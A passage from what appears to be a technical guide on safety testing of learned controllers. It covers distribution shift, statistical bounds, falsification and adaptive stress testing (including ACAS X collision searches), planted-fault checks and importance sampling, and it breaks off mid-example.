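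| System dynamics | A worn pump cuts the largest correction from 1.0 to 0.7 | With one blocked outlet at 120% load, the level rises by at least 0.1 a step |
| Disruption frequency | Two outlets block in 3% of episodes instead of 1% | The violation rate triples |
| Limits | The upper limit falls from 10 to 8 | A controller that lets the level settle at 8.2 now violates it |

If only the disruption frequency changes, the tester can reuse old test results by reweighting them. If only a limit changes, and the controller doesn't receive that limit as an input, the tester can recount the violations from the recorded safety margins. New inputs or dynamics require new episodes, because they can lead the controller into states that the old episodes never reached.

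A controller that does receive its limits as inputs also needs new episodes when they change. Ni, You and colleagues (2026), in *CORMA*, trained controllers of this kind on logged data, so that an operator could change a cost budget without retraining. They also measured how far a new set of $N$ budgets lies from those in the training data. Let $\rho_i$ be the relative change in budget $i$, so that a 10% cut gives −0.1. The distance is the root mean square of these changes, measured from the nearest set in the training data:

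$$D = \min \sqrt{\frac{\rho_1^2+\rho_2^2+\dots+\rho_N^2}{N}} .$$

If every budget falls by 5%, $D$ is 0.05. They called shifts up to 0.05 slight, up to 0.10 moderate and up to 0.15 severe. On nine simulated tasks with slight shifts, the cost on the worst constraint averaged 1.85 times its budget under an older method and 0.97 times under CORMA. The shift probably explains only part of the older method's excess, because that method already averaged 1.44 times its budget on eight of the nine tasks in the main comparison, which did not test new budgets. These are average costs, so single episodes could exceed the budget even under CORMA.

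### Unseen patients in a diabetes simulator

People with diabetes differ in how strongly they respond to insulin, and a controller can't observe this directly. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used these differences to test whether a controller that is safe for one patient is also safe for others. Their controllers recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated patients, who don't always follow the advice.

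The study, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, covers three settings (type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one) and three age groups (children, adolescents and adults). For each of the nine combinations, Kwon and colleagues trained controllers with eight constrained algorithms on a single patient, then tested the controllers on nine other patients without further training. Test episodes lasted seven days, compared with one day in training.

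The main measure is time in range, the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The second is a risk index that rises faster for low glucose than for high. A reading of 50, which is 20 below the range, scores about the same as 250, which is 70 above it.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Change | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
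|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | −10.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3 | 75.2 | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8 | 74.4 | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The paper's example of a safety requirement is a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. Every algorithm except PCPO met both targets on the training patients, but none met either target on the unseen patients. With CPO, unseen patients spend about 5.6 hours a day outside the range, compared with 3.1 hours for the training patients.

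Some of this loss may arise because the training patient in each group happened to be easier to control than the other nine, not because the other nine were unfamiliar. In that case, even a controller trained on those nine would do worse on them. Training a reference controller on each test patient would separate the two explanations. The averages also hide the result for the worst patient, which matters most for a safety claim.

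### What the predictive filter restored

Kwon and colleagues then added a filter that forecasts each patient's glucose under several candidate recommendations and makes the risky ones less likely to be chosen. The table gives time in range with the filter, then how much the filter changed it. Each figure combines the three age groups.

| Algorithm | Type 1, pump | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump |
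|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 85.5 (+4.7) | 95.1 (+13.5) | 80.0 (+5.2) |
| CUP | 73.3 (−0.2) | 80.2 (+4.2) | 84.5 (+3.7) |
| FOCOPS | 82.6 (+3.1) | 76.7 (+3.5) | 79.7 (+5.4) |
| CRPO | 83.8 (+7.8) | 86.5 (+8.0) | 85.6 (+11.8) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.6 (+8.1) | 93.0 (+14.2) | 81.8 (+4.5) |
| RCPO | 86.5 (+6.9) | 84.3 (+12.7) | 80.3 (+0.9) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.7 (+5.8) | 81.4 (+4.1) | 73.4 (+0.7) |
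| PCPO | 35.1 (−0.1) | 43.6 (+2.0) | 45.1 (+2.9) |

The filter clearly helps, but less than the paper's abstract suggests. The 13–14 point gains in the abstract for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO come only from type 2 diabetes with a pump. For type 1, Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 points, but the eight changes in the table average 4.5. Leaving out the two algorithms that got slightly worse gives almost exactly the reported figure.

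With the filter, 14 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and setting met the example targets, up from two. Averaged over the three settings, CPO, CRPO, PPO-Lagrangian and RCPO returned to roughly the time in range they had achieved on the training patients. TRPO-Lagrangian stayed about 4 points below that level, FOCOPS 8 and CUP 10. The filter could do little for PCPO because it only reorders the recommendations that a controller already favours. For such weak controllers, a simpler filter with fixed rules sometimes did better. With stronger controllers, the fixed rules often worsened results because a large insulin correction pushed glucose too low, which then triggered extra food.

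The filter also failed to restore steady glucose levels. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, variability (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) rose by 4.4 points for PPO-Lagrangian, 5.0 for RCPO and 5.5 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Time in range increased for all three, so a tester who recorded only that measure would have missed the deterioration.

Kwon and colleagues switch off the predictive check when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL. Near the boundary, small forecast errors made the filter overreact and repeatedly recommend food. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and gives carbohydrates. Between 60 and 80, the controller acts alone, even though this range includes the clinical limit of 70. The filter can steer a patient away from this range, but it provides no protection as glucose crosses the limit.

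### A 5% bound and the noise it was calibrated for

A safeguard can also rely on statistical calibration, as in *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026), which uses simulated robot arms on LIBERO, the household-task benchmark described earlier. The controller makes eight candidate movements by adding random noise to one movement, and a scorer picks the best. On its own, this method has the robot carry out a movement even if all eight are unsafe. BOKBO adds a learned predictor that scores the chosen movement for risk, and the robot abstains unless the score is below a threshold. A violation is a contact force above a limit set for each task from expert demonstrations.

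The threshold comes from past decisions with known outcomes. A simpler example shows why this can give a guarantee. Suppose a tester records the peak force in 19 episodes and takes the highest as the threshold. If the next episode comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest force, so the chance that the new one exceeds the threshold is at most 1/20, or 5%. This argument doesn't need a model of the robot, but it does require the episodes to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the new episode comes from harsher conditions, it may be more likely than the others to have the highest force, so the 5% limit is no longer guaranteed.

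Singh and colleagues calibrated BOKBO so that at most 5% of executed movements should cause a violation. They split the data into training, calibration and test sets 500 times. The table gives the percentage of splits in which the violation rate was at most 5%, the median violation rate, and the percentage of decisions on which the robot acted.

| Test condition | Splits within 5% | Median violation rate | Decisions executed |
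|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 86 | 2.7 | 78 |
| Difficulty setting doubled | 81 | 4.1 | 71 |
| Five new objects | 78 | 3.8 | 69 |
| Different set of tasks | 79 | 4.4 | 72 |
| Noise of 0.25, outside the calibrated range | 34 | 8.7 | 84 |

They report that the bound held under four shifts, but the results contain only three, plus the case with no shift. It held only in the sense that the median stayed below 5%. About one split in five exceeded the bound under each of those three shifts, compared with one in seven without any shift. Some failures are expected, since this kind of calibration controls the average over many possible calibration sets and not the result of each one.

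The calibration also supports a weaker claim than the one stated. The threshold limits violations to 5% of *all* decisions, including those where the robot abstains. If the robot acts on 78% of decisions, up to 6.4% of its movements could be violations.

The last row shows a failure of the safeguard. During calibration, the noise level ranged from 0.02 to 0.20. At 0.25, the median violation rate was 8.7%, about the same as the 8.6% without the safeguard at the calibrated noise levels. The robot also abstained less often than before, whereas it had become more cautious under the other three shifts.

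The bound began to fail almost as soon as the noise left the calibrated range. The median violation rate was 4.4% at a noise level of 0.20, 5.4% at 0.21, 6.3% at 0.22 and 11.2% at 0.30. Singh and colleagues recommend calibrating over a slightly wider range than the robot will encounter in use. That works for this noise because the developers add it themselves and can keep it within range, but they cannot set the range of weather or joint wear.

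They also tested three tasks that the predictor had not seen in training. The median violation rates were 5.2%, 5.7% and 9.4%. The paper counts the bound as holding on two of the three tasks, although all three medians are above 5%. Changing the controller had a similar effect. When they applied a predictor trained on one robot policy to another, the bound held in only 42% of splits. Developers who retrain a controller should therefore recalibrate its safeguard too.

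### A change in the load mix

A controller's overall violation rate can rise even if it behaves exactly as it did in testing, because the mix of loads can change. Suppose it violates a limit in 0.01% of episodes at normal load, 0.1% at peak load and 2% at stress load. If the test had 90% normal, 9% peak and 1% stress episodes, but the shares in use are 70%, 20% and 10%, the overall rate rises from 0.038% to 0.227%.

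| Load | Violation rate | Share in test | Contribution | Share in use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.01% | 90% | 0.009% | 70% | 0.007% |
| Peak | 0.1% | 9% | 0.009% | 20% | 0.020% |
| Stress | 2% | 1% | 0.020% | 10% | 0.200% |
| Total | | 100% | 0.038% | 100% | 0.227% |

The overall rate is six times as high, and stress load now accounts for 88% of it. Reducing the rate at normal load to zero would lower the overall rate only to 0.220%.

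In practice the tester has only upper confidence bounds on the rates, which makes the problem worse. If a test of 10,000 episodes in the original mix has no violations, the pooled bound is 0.03%, but the separate bounds for normal, peak and stress load are 0.05%, 0.45% and 4.0% (with the Bonferroni correction). Weighting these by their shares in use gives 0.52%, about 17 times the pooled bound. A tester who doesn't know the future mix should run enough episodes at each load to support the claim at that load. The claim then holds for every mix of those loads, which is another reason to test fixed stress loads separately.

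Reweighting assumes that the violation rate at each load stays the same. This may be wrong if the load mix changes for a reason that also affects the equipment. Hotter summers bring more hours of stress load, but they also make it harder for power lines to cool, so the 2% violation rate under stress load could rise too.

### A bound for any shift

There is also a bound that covers every kind of shift in the episodes, provided the limits stay the same. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of episode $x$ in testing and $Q(x)$ its probability in use. The total variation distance between them is

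$$\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |Q(x)-P(x)| .$$

Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so whatever some episodes gain, others must lose. The distance is therefore equal to the gains alone:

$$\varepsilon = \sum_x \max\{Q(x)-P(x),\,0\} .$$

Now let $V$ be the set of episodes that contain a violation. Its probability changes by

$$Q(V)-P(V) = \sum_{x\in V}\big(Q(x)-P(x)\big) \;\le\; \sum_{x\in V}\max\{Q(x)-P(x),\,0\} \;\le\; \varepsilon .$$

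The violation probability can thus rise by at most $\varepsilon$. It rises by the full $\varepsilon$ if every episode that becomes more common contains a violation and no episode that becomes less common contains one.

For the load mix above, $\varepsilon$ is half of 20% + 11% + 9%, or 20%. The bound therefore allows a violation rate of up to 20.038%, but the true rate is 0.227%. Knowing the violation rate at each load tightens the bound considerably. If these rates all lie between 0.01% and 2% and don't change, the overall rate can rise by at most 20% of the difference between those two limits, or about 0.4 percentage points.

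Without that knowledge, $\varepsilon$ soon exceeds any very small rate established by testing. The lunar robot's 5,000 clean episodes gave a bound of 0.06%. If 1% of its episodes in use took place on ground missing from the test, the bound would rise to about 1.06%. If testing established a rate of one in a million, a shift affecting one episode in ten thousand could raise the true rate a hundredfold.

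Showing that $\varepsilon$ is small enough takes as many episodes as demonstrating the violation rate directly. To establish with 95% confidence that untested conditions occur in fewer than one episode in a million, an operator would need records of about 3 million episodes in which none occurred.

Changes in dynamics are especially hard to bound because they act at every step. If next-state probabilities differ by at most $\eta$ at each step, the difference over an episode of $H$ steps can reach $H\eta$. Over 500 steps, a difference of 0.01% per step allows $\varepsilon$ to reach 5%.

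### Choosing shift tests

Since small shifts from the training conditions are enough to undermine a strong claim, testers have to measure the violation rate under realistic shifts. The most direct way is to keep whole sites, seasons or pieces of equipment out of training and test on those. Neighbouring days have similar weather, so splitting the records at random puts near-copies of the training days into the test. For a grid controller, a better test is to train on several years of records and hold back the most recent summer and winter, or to train on some substations and hold back others.

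As with training runs, the number of held-out units matters more than the number of episodes. If a controller passes at nine new sites, the 95% upper bound on the share of sites where it would fail is 28%, however long it runs at each one. The same bound would apply to nine unseen patients. Lowering it below 5% takes 59 sites without a failure, which is feasible for household devices but not for power grids. Holding out 59 winters is also infeasible. When there are too few units to test, testers have to create the shifts in a simulator and check its accuracy against field data.

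Simulated shifts should increase in steps until the controller fails. The tests in BOKBO are a good example, because the violation rates at noise levels from 0.20 to 0.30 show where the bound fails, which a single test at 0.25 would not have shown. Testers should report each step in physical units, since labels such as "severe" depend on who chose them. By the formula in *CORMA*, the 15% cut in line ratings in the transmission experiment would be at the top of the severe range, but an engineer might consider it normal for a hot day.

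A distance measure helps when a shift has no natural unit, as with a cluttered camera image. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a real robot arm to plug in a USB connector and then added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables. The robot has a safety critic, a neural network that predicts whether an action will lead to a violation. They took the critic's internal features $z$ and computed the Mahalanobis distance

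$$M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the features under familiar conditions and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, which records how they vary together. The distance averaged about 1.2 in familiar runs and was above 8.5 in the altered ones.

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for covariance, so it is larger for unusual combinations of values. Suppose electricity demand and temperature usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. A day when both are two standard deviations above average has a distance of 2.1. If demand is equally high but temperature is two standard deviations below average, the distance is 8.9, even though neither value is more extreme by itself.

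Testers can compare records from a new site with their shift tests in the same way. If the site's distances are larger than any in the tests, the testers need to run more tests. Smaller distances are less informative, because two shifts of the same size can go in different directions, and the controller may handle only one of them.

### What a distance alarm can miss

If the same distance is used in service as an alarm that stops the controller in unfamiliar conditions, it can stop the controller when there is no danger and miss dangers that are familiar. In another experiment, Shithil and Liu trained the critic on 20, 100 and 200 recordings of the arm getting stuck between two ports. As expected, the critic's uncertainty in that region fell as the number of recordings grew. The arm still got stuck there, so low uncertainty meant only that the training data had included the danger. Their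 system therefore also intervenes when the predicted risk is high.

However, the predicted risk is less reliable when conditions differ from those in training. The figures below are percentages of runs, with unsafe runs identified from both predicted risk and uncertainty.

| Task | Unsafe runs caught, familiar | Unsafe runs caught, shifted | Safe runs flagged, familiar | Safe runs flagged, shifted |
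|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a block from a stack | 92 | 73 | 6 | 12 |
| Fitting a nut on a peg | 66 | 48 | 17 | 17 |
| Plugging in a USB connector | 82 | 57 | 14 | 9 |

In the shifted USB test, the critic missed 43% of the unsafe runs, even though the features had moved far from their usual values. It also raised fewer false alarms than before, so an operator who judged it by false alarms would have thought it had improved. Shithil and Liu state that their method doesn't guarantee zero violations.

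A signal can closely track a shift in conditions and still contain almost no information about danger. In BOKBO, disagreement among the eight candidate movements had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of added noise, but almost none with violations.

Changes in dynamics may not show up in the inputs until it is too late. A patient who is unusually sensitive to insulin can have ordinary glucose readings until the first large dose takes effect, and a worn pump looks normal until the store needs its full correction. Lowering a safety limit doesn't change the inputs unless the controller receives the limit. An alarm that checks one episode at a time also can't detect that stress-load episodes have become more frequent, because each one looks like those in the test. Operators have to count these episodes to notice that they have gone from 1% to 10% of the total.

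## Searching for disruptions that cause a violation

Tests at chosen loads, combinations and shifts can miss a dangerous sequence the tester didn't think of. Even a covering array doesn't set the timing of the factors, just their values. A directed search uses the result of each run to choose the next one, so it moves towards the conditions the controller handles worst. A single violation inside the operating domain disproves the claim of zero violations, however many episodes without one came before.

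*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the sequence of disruptions in an episode and $p(\mathbf{x})$ its probability in service. The first task, falsification, is to find any $\mathbf{x}$ that leads to a violation. The second is to find the most likely failure, which is the violating sequence with the highest $p(\mathbf{x})$. The third, and the only one that gives a failure rate, is to estimate the total probability of all violating sequences. This requires sampling methods that correct for the search's bias.

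### Falsification step by step

The tester first describes the disruptions with a set of numbers small enough to search. If the store's inflow can change freely at each of 100 steps, the search has 100 numbers to choose. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a common simplification, which sets the input's value at a few evenly spaced times and connects those values with straight lines. With five such times, the search has only five numbers to choose. It can't produce a short spike between two of those times, so it will miss a controller that fails only on such spikes.

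Next, each run gets a score, the smallest safety margin in the episode:

$$\rho(\mathbf{x}) = \min_t \, m_t .$$

Each run gets a score for how far it stayed from violating a safety requirement, and a negative score means a violation. Researchers who write these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time, call this score robustness. The search can use it to identify which of two runs without violations came closer to failing. The controller's reward is often a poor substitute. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that a well-trained controller earns high rewards almost everywhere. In one common benchmark, where a cart balances a pole, every successful run earns the same reward.

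An optimiser then looks for the disruptions that give the lowest safety margin. Simulated annealing, for example, makes small random changes to the disruptions and keeps those that reduce the margin. It occasionally also accepts a change that increases the margin, so that it can escape a local minimum.

Take the store's controller from the load tests, which applies a quarter of the distance between the measured level and 5. The search can vary the load between 80% and 120%, block one outlet, and make the sensor read up to 2 too low. A short search might go like this:

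| Run | Load | Blocked outlets | Sensor reads low by | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 110% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 120% | 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 120% | 1 | 2.0 | −0.2 |

The fourth run violates the safety limit. If it starts at level 5, the level passes 10 on the twelfth step. The tester has to confirm the violation by rerunning the episode, with fresh random noise if the simulator has any, and ruling out a numerical error.

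The last step reduces the failure to the disruptions needed to cause it. Returning the load to 100% raises the margin to 0.6, clearing the outlet raises it to 2.2, and correcting the sensor raises it to 1.8, so the failure needs all three disruptions. The tester can also reduce the size of each disruption, and would find that any sensor error above 1.8 still causes the failure. Reduction matters most on large systems. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) notes that a grid controller's failure can have many potential causes and is not always easy to interpret.

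### A search agent that chooses the disruptions

A search for the smallest margin favours severe failures, which may be so improbable that no engineer would act on them. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a reinforcement learning problem with the roles reversed. The controller under test becomes part of the environment, and a second agent, the search agent, chooses the disruption $x$ at each step. Its reward is

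$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the episode ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every step before the end,}\end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is how close the episode came to a failure, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability of the disruption in the current state. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the sequences that cause a failure, the likeliest has the highest total.

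Suppose the store is a tank 10 m deep with the level at 8.5 m. The controller's correction takes three steps to arrive, so nothing counteracts the disruptions during a three-step test. At each step, independently of the others, there is a 90% chance that no outlet is blocked, a 9.99% chance that one is, and a 0.01% chance that three are. Each blocked outlet raises the level by 0.6 m in that step. The test always runs for all three steps, the bonus is 100, and the distance $d$ is in centimetres.

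| Outlets blocked at each step | Highest level | Probability | Log-likelihood | Bonus or distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 8.5 m | 73% | −0.3 | −150 | −150.3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 9.7 m | 0.9% | −4.7 | −30 | −34.7 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 10.3 m | 1 in 1,000 | −6.9 | +100 | 93.1 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 10.3 m | 1 in 12,000 | −9.4 | +100 | 90.6 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 13.9 m | 1 in a trillion | −27.6 | +100 | 72.4 |

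A search for the smallest margin would select the last row, a failure that will almost certainly never happen to the tank. The search agent's best total is in the third row, where the same small disruption occurs three times.

The distance term guides the search before it has found any failure, so its scale matters. If $d$ were in metres, the calm sequence would score −1.8 and the near miss −5.0. The search agent would then learn not to disturb the tank, unless it found a failure by chance.

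### Near mid-air collisions

Lee and colleagues developed the method to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The prototype was compiled software whose internal state could not be observed, so the search agent chose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each one-second step. The same seeds reproduce the same encounter, so the search could return to a promising point and try other continuations.

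The researchers used a statistical model built from US radar data to draw 100 realistic starting positions for two aircraft that were likely to lead to a near collision. The search agent influenced how the pilots flew, but the pilots always obeyed vertical instructions, after five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. The search found near collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters using 2,000 iterations per encounter, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters using 1,000.

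They also compared the search with random simulation on two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time. The search found more near collisions as the time increased, up to about 2,500 seconds, while random simulation found none.

The search found a near collision from 18% of starting positions, but this figure is not the risk to a flight. In about six million randomly simulated encounters with a later version of the system, the near-collision rate was 1.7 in 10,000.

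In several failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot responded to the instruction, so it sent them towards each other. In some three-aircraft encounters, the system gave all three the same climb rate to follow, and they converged without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues then ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the search agent for making only one of them fail. They searched from 2,700 starting encounters and kept the ten best sequences from each. Of these 27,000 sequences, 28 caused a near collision only with ACAS X. When they reversed the roles, 39 caused one only with TCAS. Sequences from the same encounter are often nearly identical, so it is better to compare the number of different starting encounters, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. A developer can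 use the same method to compare a retrained controller with the previous version.

### Learned controllers and equal budgets

Few studies of power, process or traffic control appear to compare search with random testing on an equal budget. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for three learned controllers in other settings. The first parks a car and fails if it collides or misses the parking space. The second keeps a humanoid robot upright and fails if the robot falls. The third drives around a track using camera images and fails if it leaves the road.

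Their method trains a model on the controller's training log to predict how an episode will unfold from a given starting configuration. A search algorithm uses these predictions to choose 50 configurations, and only those are run in the simulator. The table gives the average number of new failures found in those 50 runs, excluding exact repeats of failures in the log. The middle column shows the best older method, which also uses a learned predictor.

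| Task | Random testing | Best older predictor | DreamTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.5 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | 4 at most | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| Driving | under 1 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

Both kinds of directed search clearly beat random testing. DreamTest's lead over the older methods is smaller, and on the humanoid it could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

The budget counts only simulator runs, but DreamTest also needs ten prediction models, which take between 20 minutes and an hour each to train. The extra training is worthwhile when each test occupies a real robot, but less so when the simulator is fast. The driving result also needs some caution, because random testing seems to have drawn much easier roads than those in the training log. When Xu and colleagues reran the logged roads, 12.8% caused a failure, so 50 similar roads would produce about six failures, whereas random testing found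 fewer than one.

Power-grid researchers often make tests harder by adding an adversary that follows a fixed rule. In *Quantum-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Security Assessment* (2025), the adversary targets the most heavily loaded lines. A controller can do well against one such rule and remain weak against others. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a grid controller, based mainly on optimisation, that completed 189 of 208 held-out scenarios, partly by deliberately keeping some lines out of service. The paper tested only one attack protocol and warns that an attacker able to target a different line could exploit the lost redundancy. A search agent that learns where to attack would test this weakness directly.

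### Keeping the disruptions plausible

An adversary with no limits can make any controller fail. For example, it can block every outlet at once, or steer an oncoming car into the controller's lane at the last moment. Testers learn little about the controller from such failures, so they have to restrict the search.

Hard limits are the simplest restriction. In *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), the opponent can disconnect at most one line in each of three areas per time step. Such limits are easy to check, but they can exclude real events. This one excludes a storm that brings down two circuits on the same towers. Corso and colleagues describe a softer option, penalizing disruptions that break the domain's rules, such as traffic laws for the other cars in a driving test.

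Adaptive stress testing uses the log-likelihood to restrict its search, so its results depend on the accuracy of the underlying probability model. The tank example treated each step as independent. If a blocked outlet instead has a 90% chance of staying blocked at the next step, the sequence of three single blockages has a probability of about 8%, 80 times the earlier figure. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that ignoring even a small correlation between steps can cause random testing to miss a real failure. The model can also overestimate the probability of a failure. Some of the aircraft failures involved sudden, aggressive manoeuvres, which Lee and colleagues judged to be even rarer than their model predicted. The simulator left out the early warning of nearby traffic that real pilots receive.

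The likelihood scores are probability densities, so a low score does not necessarily mean a low risk. One near collision had a score of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, but the size of that number depends on the units. Expressing a vertical speed in feet per minute instead of feet per second divides its density by 60 at every step, or by about $10^{89}$ over 50 steps, without changing the risk. Lipkis and Agogino add that the density at one point does not indicate how many similar sequences also fail.

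A plausible disruption can cause a violation no matter what the controller does. Lee and colleagues were unsure whether any instruction could have kept the aircraft safe in some of the three-aircraft encounters. For some failures, a reference solver can determine whether a safe response existed, as in the load tests.

### Many copies of one failure

An effective search tends to keep finding similar failures. Lipkis and Agogino point out that with enough training, the best results of adaptive stress testing are all small variations on a single failure. Xu and colleagues saw this on the driving task with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters known failures and keeps the most promising versions. It found 36.8 failures per 50 runs on average, but 33.0 were exact repeats from the training log. The 3.8 new ones fell into an average of 1.1 behavioural groups. Ranking 3,000 new roads by predicted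 risk gave 12.2 new failures in 4.8 groups.

One remedy is to start the search from many different conditions, as in the aircraft experiments. Another is to reward variety. FalsifyAI, described in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), searches for small margins but also keeps inputs that produce new patterns of behaviour and starts further searches from them.

Lin and colleagues place each new test as far as possible from the nearest earlier one. If the store has been tested at loads of 80%, 84%, 92% and 108%, the next test is at 120%, 12 points from the nearest earlier test, and the one after that is at 100%. Spreading the tests out helps because a controller can pass a difficult case and fail an easier one. The tester can also direct the first tests to conditions that look difficult. Lin and colleagues report that the method cut testing costs by more than half compared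 with random testing.

Testers should report the number of distinct causes as well as the number of failures. They can count the causes by reducing each failure to the disruptions needed to produce it, because repeats of the same failure usually reduce to the same few disruptions.

### Planted faults

When a search finds no failures, either the controller has none in the domain or the search missed them. Lee and colleagues could not tell which was true of the 82 two-aircraft encounters where they found no near collision. In an overview of these methods, the Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how to determine how safe a system is when a search finds no failures.

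Testers can at least measure how good the search is by running it, with its usual budget, on copies of the controller that each have a known fault. Each fault should cause a violation somewhere in the operating domain. For the store, one fault could limit the correction to 0.7 when the level is above 8. Another, harder to find, could switch off the correction only at loads between 116% and 118%. Some faults should be rare enough that random testing would usually miss them, otherwise the check will make the search look better than it is.

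Suppose the search finds 18 of 20 planted faults. Its detection rate is then 90%, with a 95% lower confidence bound of 72%. If the tester thought beforehand that the controller had a 50% chance of containing such a fault, and the detection rate is $D$, then after a search without failures that chance falls to

$$\frac{0.5\,(1-D)}{0.5\,(1-D)+0.5} = \frac{1-D}{2-D} .$$

If the search finds nothing, the chance that the controller still has a fault is 9% when $D$, the share of faults the search detects, is 90%, and 22% when $D$ is 72%. If $D$ is only 30%, the chance is 41%, so finding nothing is weak evidence that the controller has no fault.

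The calculation assumes that the planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones. Simple changes to a controller's output may be easier to detect than a neural network's mistakes. Testers can get more realistic faults from earlier versions of the controller with known failures, or from a controller trained without frozen sensors. Even then, the detection rate applies only to the kinds of fault that the tester planted.

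Searches also involve chance, so testers should repeat them. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes an experiment that ran each search 100 times and recorded how often it found a violation. If a single run has a 30% chance of finding a certain fault, there is still a 17% chance that five independent runs will all miss it.

### Retraining on the failures

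Developers want to use the failures they find to improve the controller. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) builds the search into the training of ship controllers and compares the resulting controllers with a baseline on scenarios from falsification. But passing a scenario that was used in training is weak evidence of safety, because the controller may have learned only that case.

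Retraining can also create new failures. Xu and colleagues reran configurations from the training logs with the final version of each controller and compared the outcomes.

| Task | Configurations rerun | Failed before, passed now | Passed before, failed now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 |
| Driving | 5,162 | 227 | 291 |

Further training changed which configurations failed. On the humanoid task, more than half of the configurations that failed with the final controller had passed when they were logged earlier in training. Some of these changes are probably due to randomness in the simulator. Even so, a developer can't assume that a retrained controller will pass where the earlier version did, and any upper confidence bound based on the earlier passes applies only to that version.

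The old failures are still useful as a regression test, which checks that known problems haven't returned. To test whether the repair works more generally, developers should keep whole groups of failures with the same cause out of the retraining, as shift tests hold back whole sites or seasons. They also need to search again, because the retrained controller may fail in different places. To bound its violation rate, they need new random episodes from the operating domain.

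If developers repeat this cycle until a version passes, they also need the correction for choosing among several controllers, even if they use fresh episodes each time. If they plan for up to ten rounds, each round requires 104 clean episodes instead of 59.

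## Estimating the probability of very rare violations

A falsification search can show that a violation is possible, but not how often to expect one. Plain simulation estimates the rate as the share of random episodes that contain a violation. With a true violation probability $p$ and $N$ independent episodes, the standard error of this share, relative to $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}} .$$

Estimating a probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million episodes, because the tester needs to see about 100 violations. At ten seconds each, that is 32 years of simulated operation. The 3 million episodes without a violation that bound the rate at one in a million would give the same bound if the true rate were one in a billion. An operator who wants to compare two controllers, or to weigh the expected cost of accidents against the price of a stronger line, needs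 an estimate of the rate rather than only an upper bound.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes disruptions more frequent in the test than in service, then corrects for this by weighting each violation. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a disruption sequence $x$ in service and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. The test distribution $q$ is called the proposal. With $f(x)=1$ if the episode contains a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

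$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)\,w(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} .$$

If the proposal can produce every sequence that leads to a violation, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true probability.

Suppose that three independent disruptions each occur in 1% of episodes, and that the controller violates its limit only when all three occur together. The true probability is one in a million. The tester raises each disruption to 50%:

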